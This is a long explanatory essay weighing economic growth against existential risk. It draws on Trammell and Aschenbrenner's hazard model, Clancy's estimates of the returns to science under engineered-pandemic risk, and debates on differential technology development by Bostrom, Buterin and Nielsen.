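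In the model, humanity can survive in the long run only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. With the simulation's other parameters, humanity would eventually face about a 50% chance of catastrophe between the years 1000 and 2000, another 50% chance between 2000 and 4000 if it survived, and so on. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy by making the hazard reach that level sooner. A γ of 1.25, the figure Freeman and Groom recommend, allows survival, but the hazard would take about 310 years to halve in the long run.

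This creates a problem for anyone who wants growth both for its own sake and for safety. Extra income keeps adding a lot to well-being if γ is 1 or less, but growth makes humanity safer in this model only if γ is above 1. A value slightly above 1 gives some of each benefit, though the risk then falls slowly.

### Risks taken once

The argument so far concerns state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, such as the existence of nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as running an experiment for the first time. Gan (2026) follows Bostrom in drawing this distinction in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and notes that slowing down adds months of state risk without removing any of the development steps.

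To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on Ȧ, the speed at which technology advances:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}\dot A_t^{\zeta}x_t^{\beta}$$

If x stays constant, doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time needed to make the same advances, but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a yearly hazard of 0.1% over 100 years gave a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

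| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Chance of catastrophe over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 18.1% |

At ζ = 1, each experiment is equally dangerous however many take place at once, so the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk. Above 1, each experiment is more dangerous when more take place at once, perhaps because safety inspectors can't keep up, so faster progress raises the total risk.

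The "Russian roulette" model in Jones's *Life and Growth* has ζ = 1. Stopping growth is the only way to avoid the remaining risk, and if γ exceeds 1, people should eventually stop. Suppose γ is 2 and each doubling of technology carries a 0.7% chance of catastrophe. With Jones's value for a year of life, people should stop once they are about 14 times as rich as today. If the chance is nearly 7% per doubling, they should stop once they are about 1.6 times as rich.

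Faster progress looks safer when a careful planner sets policy. Once the planner has begun giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk even for some values of ζ well above 1, because the extra danger prompts stricter policy. But in the simulation the planner doesn't start doing this for another 25 years, and until then the limit on ζ is still 1. The result also assumes that the same sacrifice of consumption protects against several experiments at once. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

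The real world has both kinds of risk. Suppose that a stretch of technology would take T years at today's pace. Existing dangers add a to the hazard each year, and new experiments add bs² when progress runs at s times today's pace. The cumulative risk is then

$$X = \frac{T}{s}\left(a + bs^2\right) = T\left(\frac{a}{s} + bs\right)$$

which is lowest at s = √(a/b). If existing dangers add 0.1% a year and experiments at today's pace add 0.025%, the safest speed is twice today's. If experiments add 0.4%, it is half today's.

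Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision focuses on this safest rate of growth, which they describe as typically positive and possibly high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took the revision as a strong argument against slowing down, quoting its statement that the safest rate "remains positive" if there is any state risk at all. But a positive rate can still be lower than today's. The paper gives good reason not to stop growth for ever, but it doesn't establish that the world should speed up.

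### Can money buy enough safety?

Thorstad criticised the first version for linking risk to consumption. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, he objects that the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself, so choosing to consume less may not make people much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the 2024 version avoids this criticism because it has technology raise the risk directly.

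It escapes only if β exceeds α. Once someone has published a recipe for a deadly virus, giving up consumption may do little to reduce the danger. If α were 2.5 and β were 2, doubling technology would raise the hazard by 41% even if people put all the gains into safety. Catastrophe would then be certain unless consumption fell to zero, and the speed of growth would affect only when it happened.

Some evidence suggests that safety is currently cheap. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a β of at least about 87, far above the 2 in their simulation, though they don't claim that β stays constant as sacrifices grow. If β did stay constant, the simulated planner would already be giving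 up about 3% of consumption, over $2 trillion a year worldwide, and would have cut today's hazard by roughly 95%.

Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the relevant sacrifices, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. Even so, either safety is much harder to buy than Shulman and Thornley believe, or governments behave very differently from the planner. Shulman and Thornley think governments spend far too little.

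If they are right, paying for safety directly is a much cheaper way to reduce risk than speeding up growth. At the price they estimate, matching the 0.7-percentage-point reduction from a ten-year leap in the simulation would cost about $2.8 trillion, or 4% of one year's world consumption. The price would rise as the best projects ran out, but Ord thinks that advancing progress by even one year might take a year's work from everyone alive. Growth has other benefits, and its effect on safety may add to them, but that effect is a weak reason to choose growth over safety work.

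### Would governments behave like the planner?

The curve appears at any positive discount rate, so the planner doesn't have to be a longtermist. A planner who discounts more heavily waits longer to act. The simulated planner discounts at 2% a year, and Cowen would reject much of that as pure time preference. At 0.1%, the planner would have begun making sacrifices decades ago. Someone who accepts Cowen's first premise should therefore want stricter safety policy than this planner chooses, at every level of wealth.

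The world's many governments are a harder problem. Suppose there were 20 equal countries, and each made its own sacrifices for safety and counted only the benefit to its own people. With the simulation's parameters, they would start making sacrifices more than a century later than a single planner would, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65% to a few per cent. Faster growth would still help, because the countries would start sooner, but survival would depend far more on whether they could cooperate.

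Rivalry is worse than this free-riding. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. The planner gives up only consumption for safety, and consumption matters less as people get richer. A country that slows its weapons programme also gives up some protection from enemies, and richer people have more to lose in a defeat. If countries respond to a rival's progress by cutting their own safety work, faster progress raises the hazard at each stage, as it does when ζ is above 1.

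Research on AI races reaches a similar conclusion. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology. Currie (2026), in a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, is a little more hopeful, finding that if racing raises consumption, the racers eventually stop once they are rich enough, though they often take more risk than they should before then. There is less reason for hope when the prize is military security, so the finding offers little reassurance about war between great powers, which worries Cowen most.

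Faster growth can also backfire if it speeds up dangers but not protections. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the risk of catastrophe rises as technology advances and falls as safeguards improve on a fixed timetable. At the original pace of growth, the safeguards improve fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving. If technology grows faster, that chance falls to zero. Treaties and trust between governments may be safeguards of this kind, because they take years to build however fast laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result covers only an acceleration that brings everything forward together. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more to prevent a deadly pandemic than speeding up or slowing down all research.

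## Which is more dangerous, faster science or a stagnant economy?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model covers technology in general. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) quantifies one danger, that faster progress in biology will help terrorists engineer deadlier viruses. Clancy ran innovation grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so he was partly judging his own programme. He told 80,000 Hours that he had at first thought the benefits of science were too obvious to question.

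Clancy considers science as a whole because many of the grants he could make would speed up all of it. Better peer review and more visas for skilled immigrants, for instance, would help dangerous research along with the rest. Even harmless work can have surprising results, as when demand for video games led to the chips that later made large language models possible. He leaves out the risks of AI itself because companies drive progress there more than universities do.

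### What would a year without science cost?

Clancy imagines that all science stops for a year and then resumes. He estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so people notice little at first. After that, they are 0.25% poorer than they would have been without the pause, and in his preferred model their health is about seven months behind.

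In return, the dangerous period starts a year later. Clancy assumes that in about 2038 small groups will become able to engineer much worse pandemics, adding a fixed amount, d, to everyone's yearly chance of dying. He calls this period the "time of perils", a borrowed term that he uses only for the biological danger. He counts future people's well-being in full, but he assumes a 2% chance each year that advanced AI or some other upheaval makes past trends useless as a guide. His calculation therefore in effect discounts the benefits of science by 2% a year.

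He explains the trade-off with a parent who can delay the danger by one year. If her child dies in that year, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are lost. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the extra science, which makes his life 0.125% better through income and 0.261% better through health. If U is the well-being in one lifetime, the break-even danger d* satisfies

$$2d^*U = (0.125\% + 0.261\%)\,U, \qquad d^* \approx 0.19\%$$

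If she also cares about her great-grandchild, three lives are at stake and two of them benefit, so d* rises to 0.26%. Clancy's full models give 0.13% and 0.15%. The lower figure is roughly equivalent to covid-19 killing the same share of the world's population every year as it did in 2021.

### How much danger do forecasters expect?

Clancy takes his estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists. They made predictions, debated them first within their own group and then with the other, and revised their forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median biosecurity expert gave about 10%.

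Turning these answers into a yearly death rate takes some guesswork, such as assuming that a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average. Clancy calculates an added risk of death of 0.0021% a year from the superforecasters' answers, equivalent to as many deaths as covid caused in 2021 every 50 or 60 years. The experts' answers give 0.0385%, equivalent to that many deaths about every three years.

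The table shows how much good a dollar spent on science does, compared with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast | Added chance of death per year | Return if health gains compound | Return if health gains taper off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

Clancy prefers the model in the last column, where the number of births stays fixed and medicine gradually reaches a limit on how far it can extend life. In the other model, one year of science raises population growth permanently, so much of the return comes from people who would otherwise never have been born. In the last column, the danger the experts forecast cancels almost a third of the return. It would have to be more than three times as bad to cancel all of it.

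### What if the pandemic kills everyone?

The risk of extinction could reverse this result. Clancy infers a yearly extinction risk during the dangerous period of one in 625,000 from the superforecasters and one in 4,375 from the experts. In his preferred model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the whole world's present well-being, or 11 days. If it also exposes humanity to one more year of danger, the break-even value of the future on the superforecasters' estimate is

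$$0.03 \times 625{,}000 \approx 19{,}000 \text{ years of present world well-being}$$

On the experts' estimate, it is only 95 years. Cowen's forecast falls between the two figures. If 10 billion people live for another 750 years, their future is worth about 940 years of the present world's well-being, or a few thousand if they keep getting richer. He should therefore want faster science if the superforecasters are right and a pause if the experts are right.

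The 95-year limit is strict partly because Clancy's 2% rate shrinks the benefits of science but not the loss from extinction. If the 0.25% gain in income lasted as long as humanity does, it would make each year about 0.06% better on Clancy's scale, even if people were ten times richer. A year of the extinction risk that the experts forecast would reduce the expected value of the future by 0.023%. The benefits of science would then outweigh the risk over any long future. The result therefore depends as much on Cowen's weakest premise, that gains last, as on the forecasts.

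Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for three reasons:

- The tournament asked people to predict one another's answers, and those who did this best expected less risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% in the bottom fifth.
- Pessimism seems to spill over between subjects. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%.
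- In an earlier study, experts' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Apparently there was one.

The second reason is the best. Knowing what other people will say is different from knowing what will happen. Even if the true average were 2.75 attacks, there would be one or none about a quarter of the time. There were also only 14 biosecurity experts, so their median could easily have been different.

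### Could faster science shorten the danger?

Even if the experts are right, Clancy gives two reasons why faster science might not raise the risk of extinction. One is that the necessary discoveries may already be published, with only AI needed to make them usable. He gives this a 50% chance, and if it is true, a pause in science would come too late to delay the danger.

He also gives even odds that science would help end the danger sooner. American medical research money roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and it moved quickly towards AIDS in the 1980s and bioterrorism in the 2000s. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned covid-19. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic will rise from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% by mid-century, then fall to 0.13%. If science brings both the rise and the fall forward, humanity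 may spend the same amount of time in danger, or less. But the funding record shows only that scientists work on new threats, and defences against a virus designed to evade them may be much harder to find than a covid vaccine was.

Multiplying these guesses gives the chance that the risk is high, that science can still affect it and that faster science makes it worse:

$$25\% \times 50\% \times 50\% \approx 6\%$$

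Clancy doesn't weigh that 6% against the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from past experience, but a rough calculation is worth doing. If the experts' estimate of extinction risk applied only in that 6% of cases, and faster science otherwise had no effect on extinction, its benefits would equal its harms when the future was worth about 2,000 years of present well-being. That is within the range of Cowen's forecast and far below what most longtermists expect. But the calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science shortens the dangerous period. If the benefit in that case were as large as the harm, the two would cancel, and the answer would again depend on income and health.

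Clancy therefore recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate aims. A funder should usually judge a project to speed up science by its ordinary benefits and pay for protection against pandemics separately. It should make exceptions for unusually dangerous work, such as experiments that make viruses more infectious. He compares this to cutting taxes to help growth while subsidising renewable energy to limit climate change. The approach works if there are good safety projects to fund. Clancy believes there are, but his report doesn't examine them.

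### What has changed since the forecasts?

The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and AI has since become much better at laboratory biology. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book that Clancy cites, argues that the main obstacle to making such weapons has been the difficulty of the research. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), several AI models have beaten human experts at finding errors in written laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1%, against 38.4% for people with a relevant degree and hands-on experience. Several models still trailed the experts on a separate troubleshooting test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.8 points behind. These are models from 2025, and written tests don't show whether a novice could grow a virus with AI's help.

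Such results are a reason to expect more danger than people did in 2022. They also make it more likely that Clancy's pause would come too late. If AI companies are removing the main obstacle, slowing university science does less to keep these weapons out of reach. The results therefore strengthen the case for protecting against engineered pandemics, but not necessarily for slowing science in general.

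Newer work also supports listening to the specialists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes domain experts as the most valid source for judging how an AI's abilities translate into real harm. Participants saw superforecasters as a possible partial substitute. This judgement concerns method and doesn't compare track records, but it makes Clancy's three-in-four confidence in the superforecasters look a little high. If the two groups were equally likely to be right, his 6% would become 12.5%, and the rough break-even value of the future would fall to about 900 years.

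### Does slow growth make people intolerant?

Clancy's pause lasts only a year, but people who fear stagnation are thinking of decades, and their oldest worry is political. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes the historical case in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most incomes are rising, people can see that they are better off than before and care less about how they compare with others, so they are more willing to give outsiders a chance. When incomes stall, they try to protect their position relative to others. On this view, even a rich country can turn against minorities and democracy if it stops growing.

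His American examples include the farm depression of the late nineteenth century, when segregation spread, and the long boom after the Second World War, which brought the civil rights laws. In Germany, the slump of the early 1930s helped the Nazis take power.

Peter Thiel, a technology investor, goes further and has told effective altruists that continued stagnation in rich countries leads only to apocalypse, while innovation at least offers a chance of getting through. Some readers think Cowen has a similar worry. The reasoning is that stagnation makes politics zero-sum, so one group can gain only at another's expense. Suppose a group with a fifth of national income wants to be 10% richer. At 2% growth, it gets there in five years without taking from anyone. At zero growth, everyone else has to become 2.5% poorer.

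The historical evidence for this is suggestive but weak. It comes from a few countries, and the causes can run the other way, since intolerance and political violence also damage economies. The Depression helped Hitler, but it also led to the New Deal in the United States, which Friedman treats as an exception. China has grown very fast for decades without becoming a democracy, and Japan has remained a peaceful democracy despite slow growth since the early 1990s. The most frightening cases also involve a collapse in income, so we can learn little from them about what happens when growth falls from 2% to 1%, which is closer to what is at stake in most growth policies.

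Thiel's version has even less support, because it depends on stagnation causing wars between great powers as well as ugly politics at home. Europe was growing quickly before 1914, and Germany's growth was one reason its neighbours feared it.

### Is it safe to stand still?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that stagnation is dangerous even if nobody's politics get worse. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays where he is. A world that stops inventing stays exposed to the weapons it already has, as the stagnant world does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

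Clancy's forecasts suggest that if progress stopped just after engineered pandemics became easy to make, the chance of extinction over a century would be 2.3% at the experts' level of risk and 0.016% at the superforecasters'. If progress stopped a few years earlier, the world would avoid this danger but still face the risk of nuclear war. Stagnation is therefore much worse at some stages than at others, and nobody can choose when it happens.

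It also gives a way to compare the two dangers. Cutting the chance of a century-long stall by one percentage point avoids one year of exposure on average, the same amount that Clancy's extra year of science adds. A year's worth of faster science would therefore offset its own extinction risk if it made such a stall at least one percentage point less likely. Neither Clancy nor MacAskill shows that it would. A single year's advance seems unlikely to have that much effect, though a reform that kept research productive for generations might.

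### Would slower growth buy time?

Some people who work on AI safety welcome a slow economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a founder of the research institute MIRI, argues for this view in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for "friendly AI", a superhuman AI that reliably shares human aims. Yudkowsky grew up believing that growth was one of the best things in human life, and he still thought so if progress would otherwise continue smoothly. But he expected the future to depend on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

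Yudkowsky thought that making AI friendly would take a long series of insights, each building on the last, so adding researchers would help only a little. People could build unfriendly AI by combining many separate pieces of work with a lot of computing power. Growth supplies more researchers and computers, so it should speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He said he would rather the deadline for friendly AI were 2055 than 2035.

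In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the race between friendly and unfriendly AI. Unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 and gets one. Unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years if the economy never grows, and after about 36 if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year.

In both cases, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by the deadline. If both kinds of work grow at the same rate, slower growth helps only by leaving more years for something else to change. Yudkowsky expected such a change, because the movement that cared about the problem was growing faster than the economy. If safety work grows by 10% a year whatever the economy does, it reaches 2,000 units after about 56 years, well before the deadline in the stagnant world. But if the rest of AI grows by 5% a year, safety work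 reaches only about 320 units by the deadline.

The argument is much weaker if slow growth also holds back the safety movement, which relies on donations. Another commenter pointed out that research is a tiny part of the world economy, so the cause of a slowdown matters more than the slowdown itself. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would hurt growth but speed up military technology. Yudkowsky agreed that almost anything could outweigh the general effect. He didn't recommend trying to slow the economy, which he thought would achieve very little and often be risky. He was asking whether a decent person should pass up chances to help it grow.

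Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument depended on too many uncertain claims for this to be the most important effect of growth. But the following year he reached a related conclusion without relying on any forecast about AI. He accepted that progress is probably the main thing to care about over the next century, and perhaps the next five. He expected it to level off eventually, however, so later generations would gain nothing from a head start. If the world of 1900 had replaced the world of 1800, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, but later events would just have happened 100 years sooner. Because faster progress brings on new problems almost as quickly as it improves our ability to solve them, he thought it much more important to change which kinds of progress come first.

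If he is right that progress levels off, Clancy's 0.25% income gain can't last as long as humanity does, though the earlier comparison with extinction risk assumed it would.

Christiano sees in the historical record about a thousand years of nearly continuous technological progress, with no sign that it might stop for good. Crawford, in an exchange with Collier, already sees signs of a slowdown. If progress can stall for centuries, MacAskill's argument applies and Christiano's comparison to a 100-year delay is too mild.

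Christiano does allow one possible argument for growth. A fast-growing society might be kinder or better run than a slow-growing one with the same technology, and so handle each new danger better. Friedman's theory is of this kind, because it depends on how fast people are getting richer, not how rich they are. Christiano thought there was some evidence for the idea but called it speculative, and Friedman's cases add little support. They suggest that growing countries treat minorities better, but showing that growth makes the world safer would also require evidence that these countries are more careful with their weapons.

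## Do growth and safety have to compete?

Clancy recommends speeding up science and paying separately for protection against pandemics, while Christiano would rather change which kinds of progress come first. Both ideas avoid a choice between growth and survival. Governments and donors can change the mix of new technologies without slowing progress overall. They can also fund both aims and decide only where the next dollar would do more good. Cowen hopes that better institutions will serve both aims, but that hope is weakest for inventions that make new weapons possible, where changing the mix should help most.

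### Protection before danger

In 2002, Bostrom proposed changing the mix of technologies, under the name differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a later definition of Bostrom's, under which people should slow down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

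Suppose, as Clancy does, that small groups become able to engineer much worse pandemics in 2038 and that good defences arrive in 2058, leaving a dangerous period of 20 years. If all of science were a year ahead, both dates would come a year earlier and the period would still last 20 years. If all research ran 10% faster from 2026, the period would shrink to about 18 years. If only defensive research ran 10% faster, it would shrink to about 17 years and would still start in 2038. Defensive work is a small part of all research, so speeding it up should cost much less than speeding up everything.

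Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They start from climate policy, where low-emission technologies have advanced ahead of others. Policymakers can favour substitutes such as solar power, which supplies the same electricity as coal with less harm; defences such as vaccines; and safety technologies that make a risky process less dangerous. This requires foreseeing what a technology will do and changing the timing of its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that trying can be worthwhile even after a harmful technology has spread. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the principle and considers halting some technologies altogether.

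Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned it into a political philosophy. He wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He points out that even the world wars look small on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, and he thinks delaying progress by a decade would be extremely harmful. But he doubts that the profit motive will lead people to develop the right technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

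Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants defences that people can use without handing more power to a government or a company, since whoever holds that power may become the danger. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, and he thinks this helps explain how it could leave so much power to its cantons.

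Cowen's optimism relies heavily on problems like smog, which people fixed after living with the damage for years. Nobody would be left to repair the damage after human extinction, so these successes are weak evidence that we could handle the worst dangers.

### Clean air against an engineered virus

Pandemic defence is the best argument for d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Buildings already filter their air. Pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends after two months without a lockdown.

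A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why several partial defences could be enough. Suppose each infected person infects three others, with a new round of infections every five days. Filters halve transmission, while masks and staying at home cut it by 40%.

| Protection | People infected by each case | New cases in the sixth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | about 73,000 |
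| Masks and staying at home | 1.8 | about 3,400 |
| Filters | 1.5 | about 1,100 |
| Both | 0.9 | about 50 |

The two measures together stop the outbreak, though neither does alone. Filters alone still keep case numbers low for a month, which is how long Buterin hopes a vaccine would take.

Filters also have an advantage over vaccines as a defence against terrorists. A vaccine has to match the virus, and a skilled attacker might design a virus to escape it. Nielsen mentions an experiment that accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. A filter catches particles whatever genes they carry, and nobody can use one to start a pandemic. Filters would also prevent some ordinary colds and flu, so better health and fewer lost working days would offset part of their cost. Buterin finds the same overlap between safety and economic benefit in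 solar panels and batteries, which provide cheap energy and supply power when the grid fails.

If each case infected ten people, both measures together would only cut that to three, so the disease would keep spreading. Filters also do little against a disease that spreads by touch. But they would slow many airborne viruses, giving people more time to respond, and a government could start installing filters without knowing which virus is coming.

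### Who decides what counts as defence?

Few technologies are as harmless as an air filter. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Buterin concedes that some technologies fall on both sides, and that their roles can change over time. He thinks this ambiguity is no worse than the vagueness of words like "freedom" or "equality". But a research agency has to decide which grants to approve, and the technologies that are hardest to classify may matter most.

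Sensible people can also choose the wrong technology. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs to make their products safer, and a committee for differential development would probably have approved the switch. It took decades for anyone to understand that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

Defensive work can also create dangers. Companies that make custom DNA check the requested sequences against a list of known pathogens. According to Nielsen, members of the consortium that runs this screening make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. The screening is useful, but a list of the most dangerous viruses could also help an attacker. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the culprit was an army scientist who worked on defences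 against anthrax.

Even a perfect forecast is useful only if someone can act on it, and one half of Bostrom's principle is much easier to act on than the other. A single foundation can speed up a defence by funding it, but delaying a dangerous technology requires nearly every country and company to cooperate, and Buterin warns that whoever cheats will get ahead. He also says that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, though he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The case for speeding up defences is therefore much stronger than the case for a general power to decide which technologies the world may have.

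But speeding up defences may not be enough. Critics told Buterin that if superintelligent AI is only about six years away, the world has too little time to build its defences and must also slow down the dangerous work. He calls this the most compelling objection to his first essay. He now supports legal liability for harm done with AI, and if that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two. One of his liability proposals would also encourage defence. A laboratory would have to pay if an AI hijacked its computers and did terrible damage, so every laboratory would have a reason to secure them.

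### What if there is no defence?

Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI until 2015 and then began to doubt that he should have, worries about a deeper problem: "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a discovery is such a recipe can depend on what came before it. For example, a virus that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is already immune. In such cases, making discoveries in the right order could save civilisation.

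But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which no defence could stop, whatever order people invented things in. One of his more plausible examples is self-replicating machines that consume the living world. Speeding up defences would not help against such a recipe, and the only protection would be to avoid discovering it.

He offers no proof that such recipes exist. He says his belief rests on intuitions that are more common among physicists and chemists than among economists, who have little feeling for how much power is hidden in matter. That explains the disagreement reasonably well, but it isn't a reason to side with the physicists. Still, few people in 1900 would have believed that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city, so it would be rash to assume that every future weapon will have an affordable defence.

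Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence, by which he means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to find these recipes sooner. He is also sceptical of the usual remedy, which is to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He thinks this work can speed up the danger, because it makes the systems more attractive to customers and so brings in money for more powerful ones. He expects other people to then build versions without the safeguards.

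Nielsen thinks this is because markets supply only some kinds of safety. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, its sales never recovered and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and stay away. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on people other than the customer or takes decades to appear. Nielsen therefore wants far more effort on "non-market" safety, which companies have no short-term reason to provide.

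His own proposal is "coceleration", which means advancing safety and capability together, as long as the supply of safety keeps up. He discusses two ways of doing this:

- Governments could tax dangerous AI systems according to the harm they might do to others. Nielsen admits that nobody knows how to set the rate. The last three American administrations before he wrote put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, under $10 and over $200, and that harm is far easier to measure.
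- Governments could watch for dangerous activity in ways that also limit their own power. DNA companies might keep encrypted records of every order, for example, which an outside authority could unlock only if a suspicious new disease appeared. Nielsen calls this an idea of last resort, because surveillance has so often served tyrants.

Coceleration avoids a choice between growth and safety only while safety keeps up with capability. If safety falls behind, a cocelerationist has to slow capability down, which brings back the original dispute. Nielsen doesn't say how anyone would know whether the supply of safety was sufficient. He began as an instinctive decelerationist and now thinks coceleration is worth developing, but in 2024 he doubted that any leading AI company was making large enough sacrifices for non-market safety.

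### Where should the next dollar go?

Changing the mix doesn't settle how much to spend on safety and how much on growth. A funder can decide this without judging which cause matters more overall, because the value of the next dollar also depends on how much others already spend on each.

Suppose that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. If the world spends G on research for growth and S on preventing existential catastrophe, the total value is

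$$V = I_G \ln G + I_S \ln S$$

and the next dollar is worth

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial G} = \frac{I_G}{G}, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial S} = \frac{I_S}{S}$$

I<sub>G</sub> and I<sub>S</sub> are the importance of growth and safety, measured by how much good doubling each field's budget would do. Even if extinction were the worst thing imaginable, I<sub>S</sub> could still be small if nobody knew how to prevent it. Cowen worries that this is true of war.

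Ord estimates S at $100 million a year. If G is $3 trillion a year, a round and purely illustrative figure for all research and development, then G is 30,000 times S, and the next dollar should go to safety unless growth is at least 30,000 times as important. People who put survival first often have something like this in mind when they call their cause neglected.

The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish and on what counts as safety spending. If the next dollar is worth I/S<sup>η</sup>, η = 1 gives the logarithmic case, and a smaller η means that returns fall more slowly. Ord's figure for safety spending leaves out the cost of regulation, among other things, so the table's last column uses an invented figure of $100 billion. The table shows how many times more good the next dollar does in safety, assuming that it would do equal good in both fields if their budgets were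 equal.

| How returns diminish | Safety spending of $100 million | Safety spending of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (η = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Slowly (η = 0.5) | 173 | 5.5 |
| Logarithmically (η = 1) | 30,000 | 30 |

Safety comes out ahead whenever returns diminish, but a factor of 5.5 is small enough that a disagreement about importance could reverse the ranking. The formula also may not hold for very small fields. The first few million dollars might achieve little until there are enough trained people to hire, in which case a field could be neglected partly because money is hard to use there.

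The factor of 30,000 has a more serious problem. A donor who cares about growth rarely pays for average research. She might fund a campaign to let cities build more housing or to get new drugs tested faster, and few people pay for such campaigns. If the world spends $300 million a year on them, another invented figure, G is only three times S. A dollar spent on growth policy could then compete with a dollar spent on safety, even though the world spends far more on growth as a whole. So the comparison should be between the particular things a donor can fund.

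The formula also explains why a large funder might support both aims when a small donor shouldn't. Suppose two fields each receive $100 million a year, and safety is twice as important as growth policy. Safety should get all of the next $100 million, because an extra dollar does more good there until its budget is twice that of growth policy. Beyond that point, safety should get two dollars for every dollar that goes to growth. Someone with $1,000 to give should therefore choose safety, while a funder with $400 million should give $300 million to safety and $100 million to growth.

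### One funder, both aims

Coefficient Giving is large enough for this reasoning to apply. It has directed over $4 billion in grants across all its causes since 2014, and it runs its Abundance and Growth Fund alongside its work on AI and other catastrophic risks.

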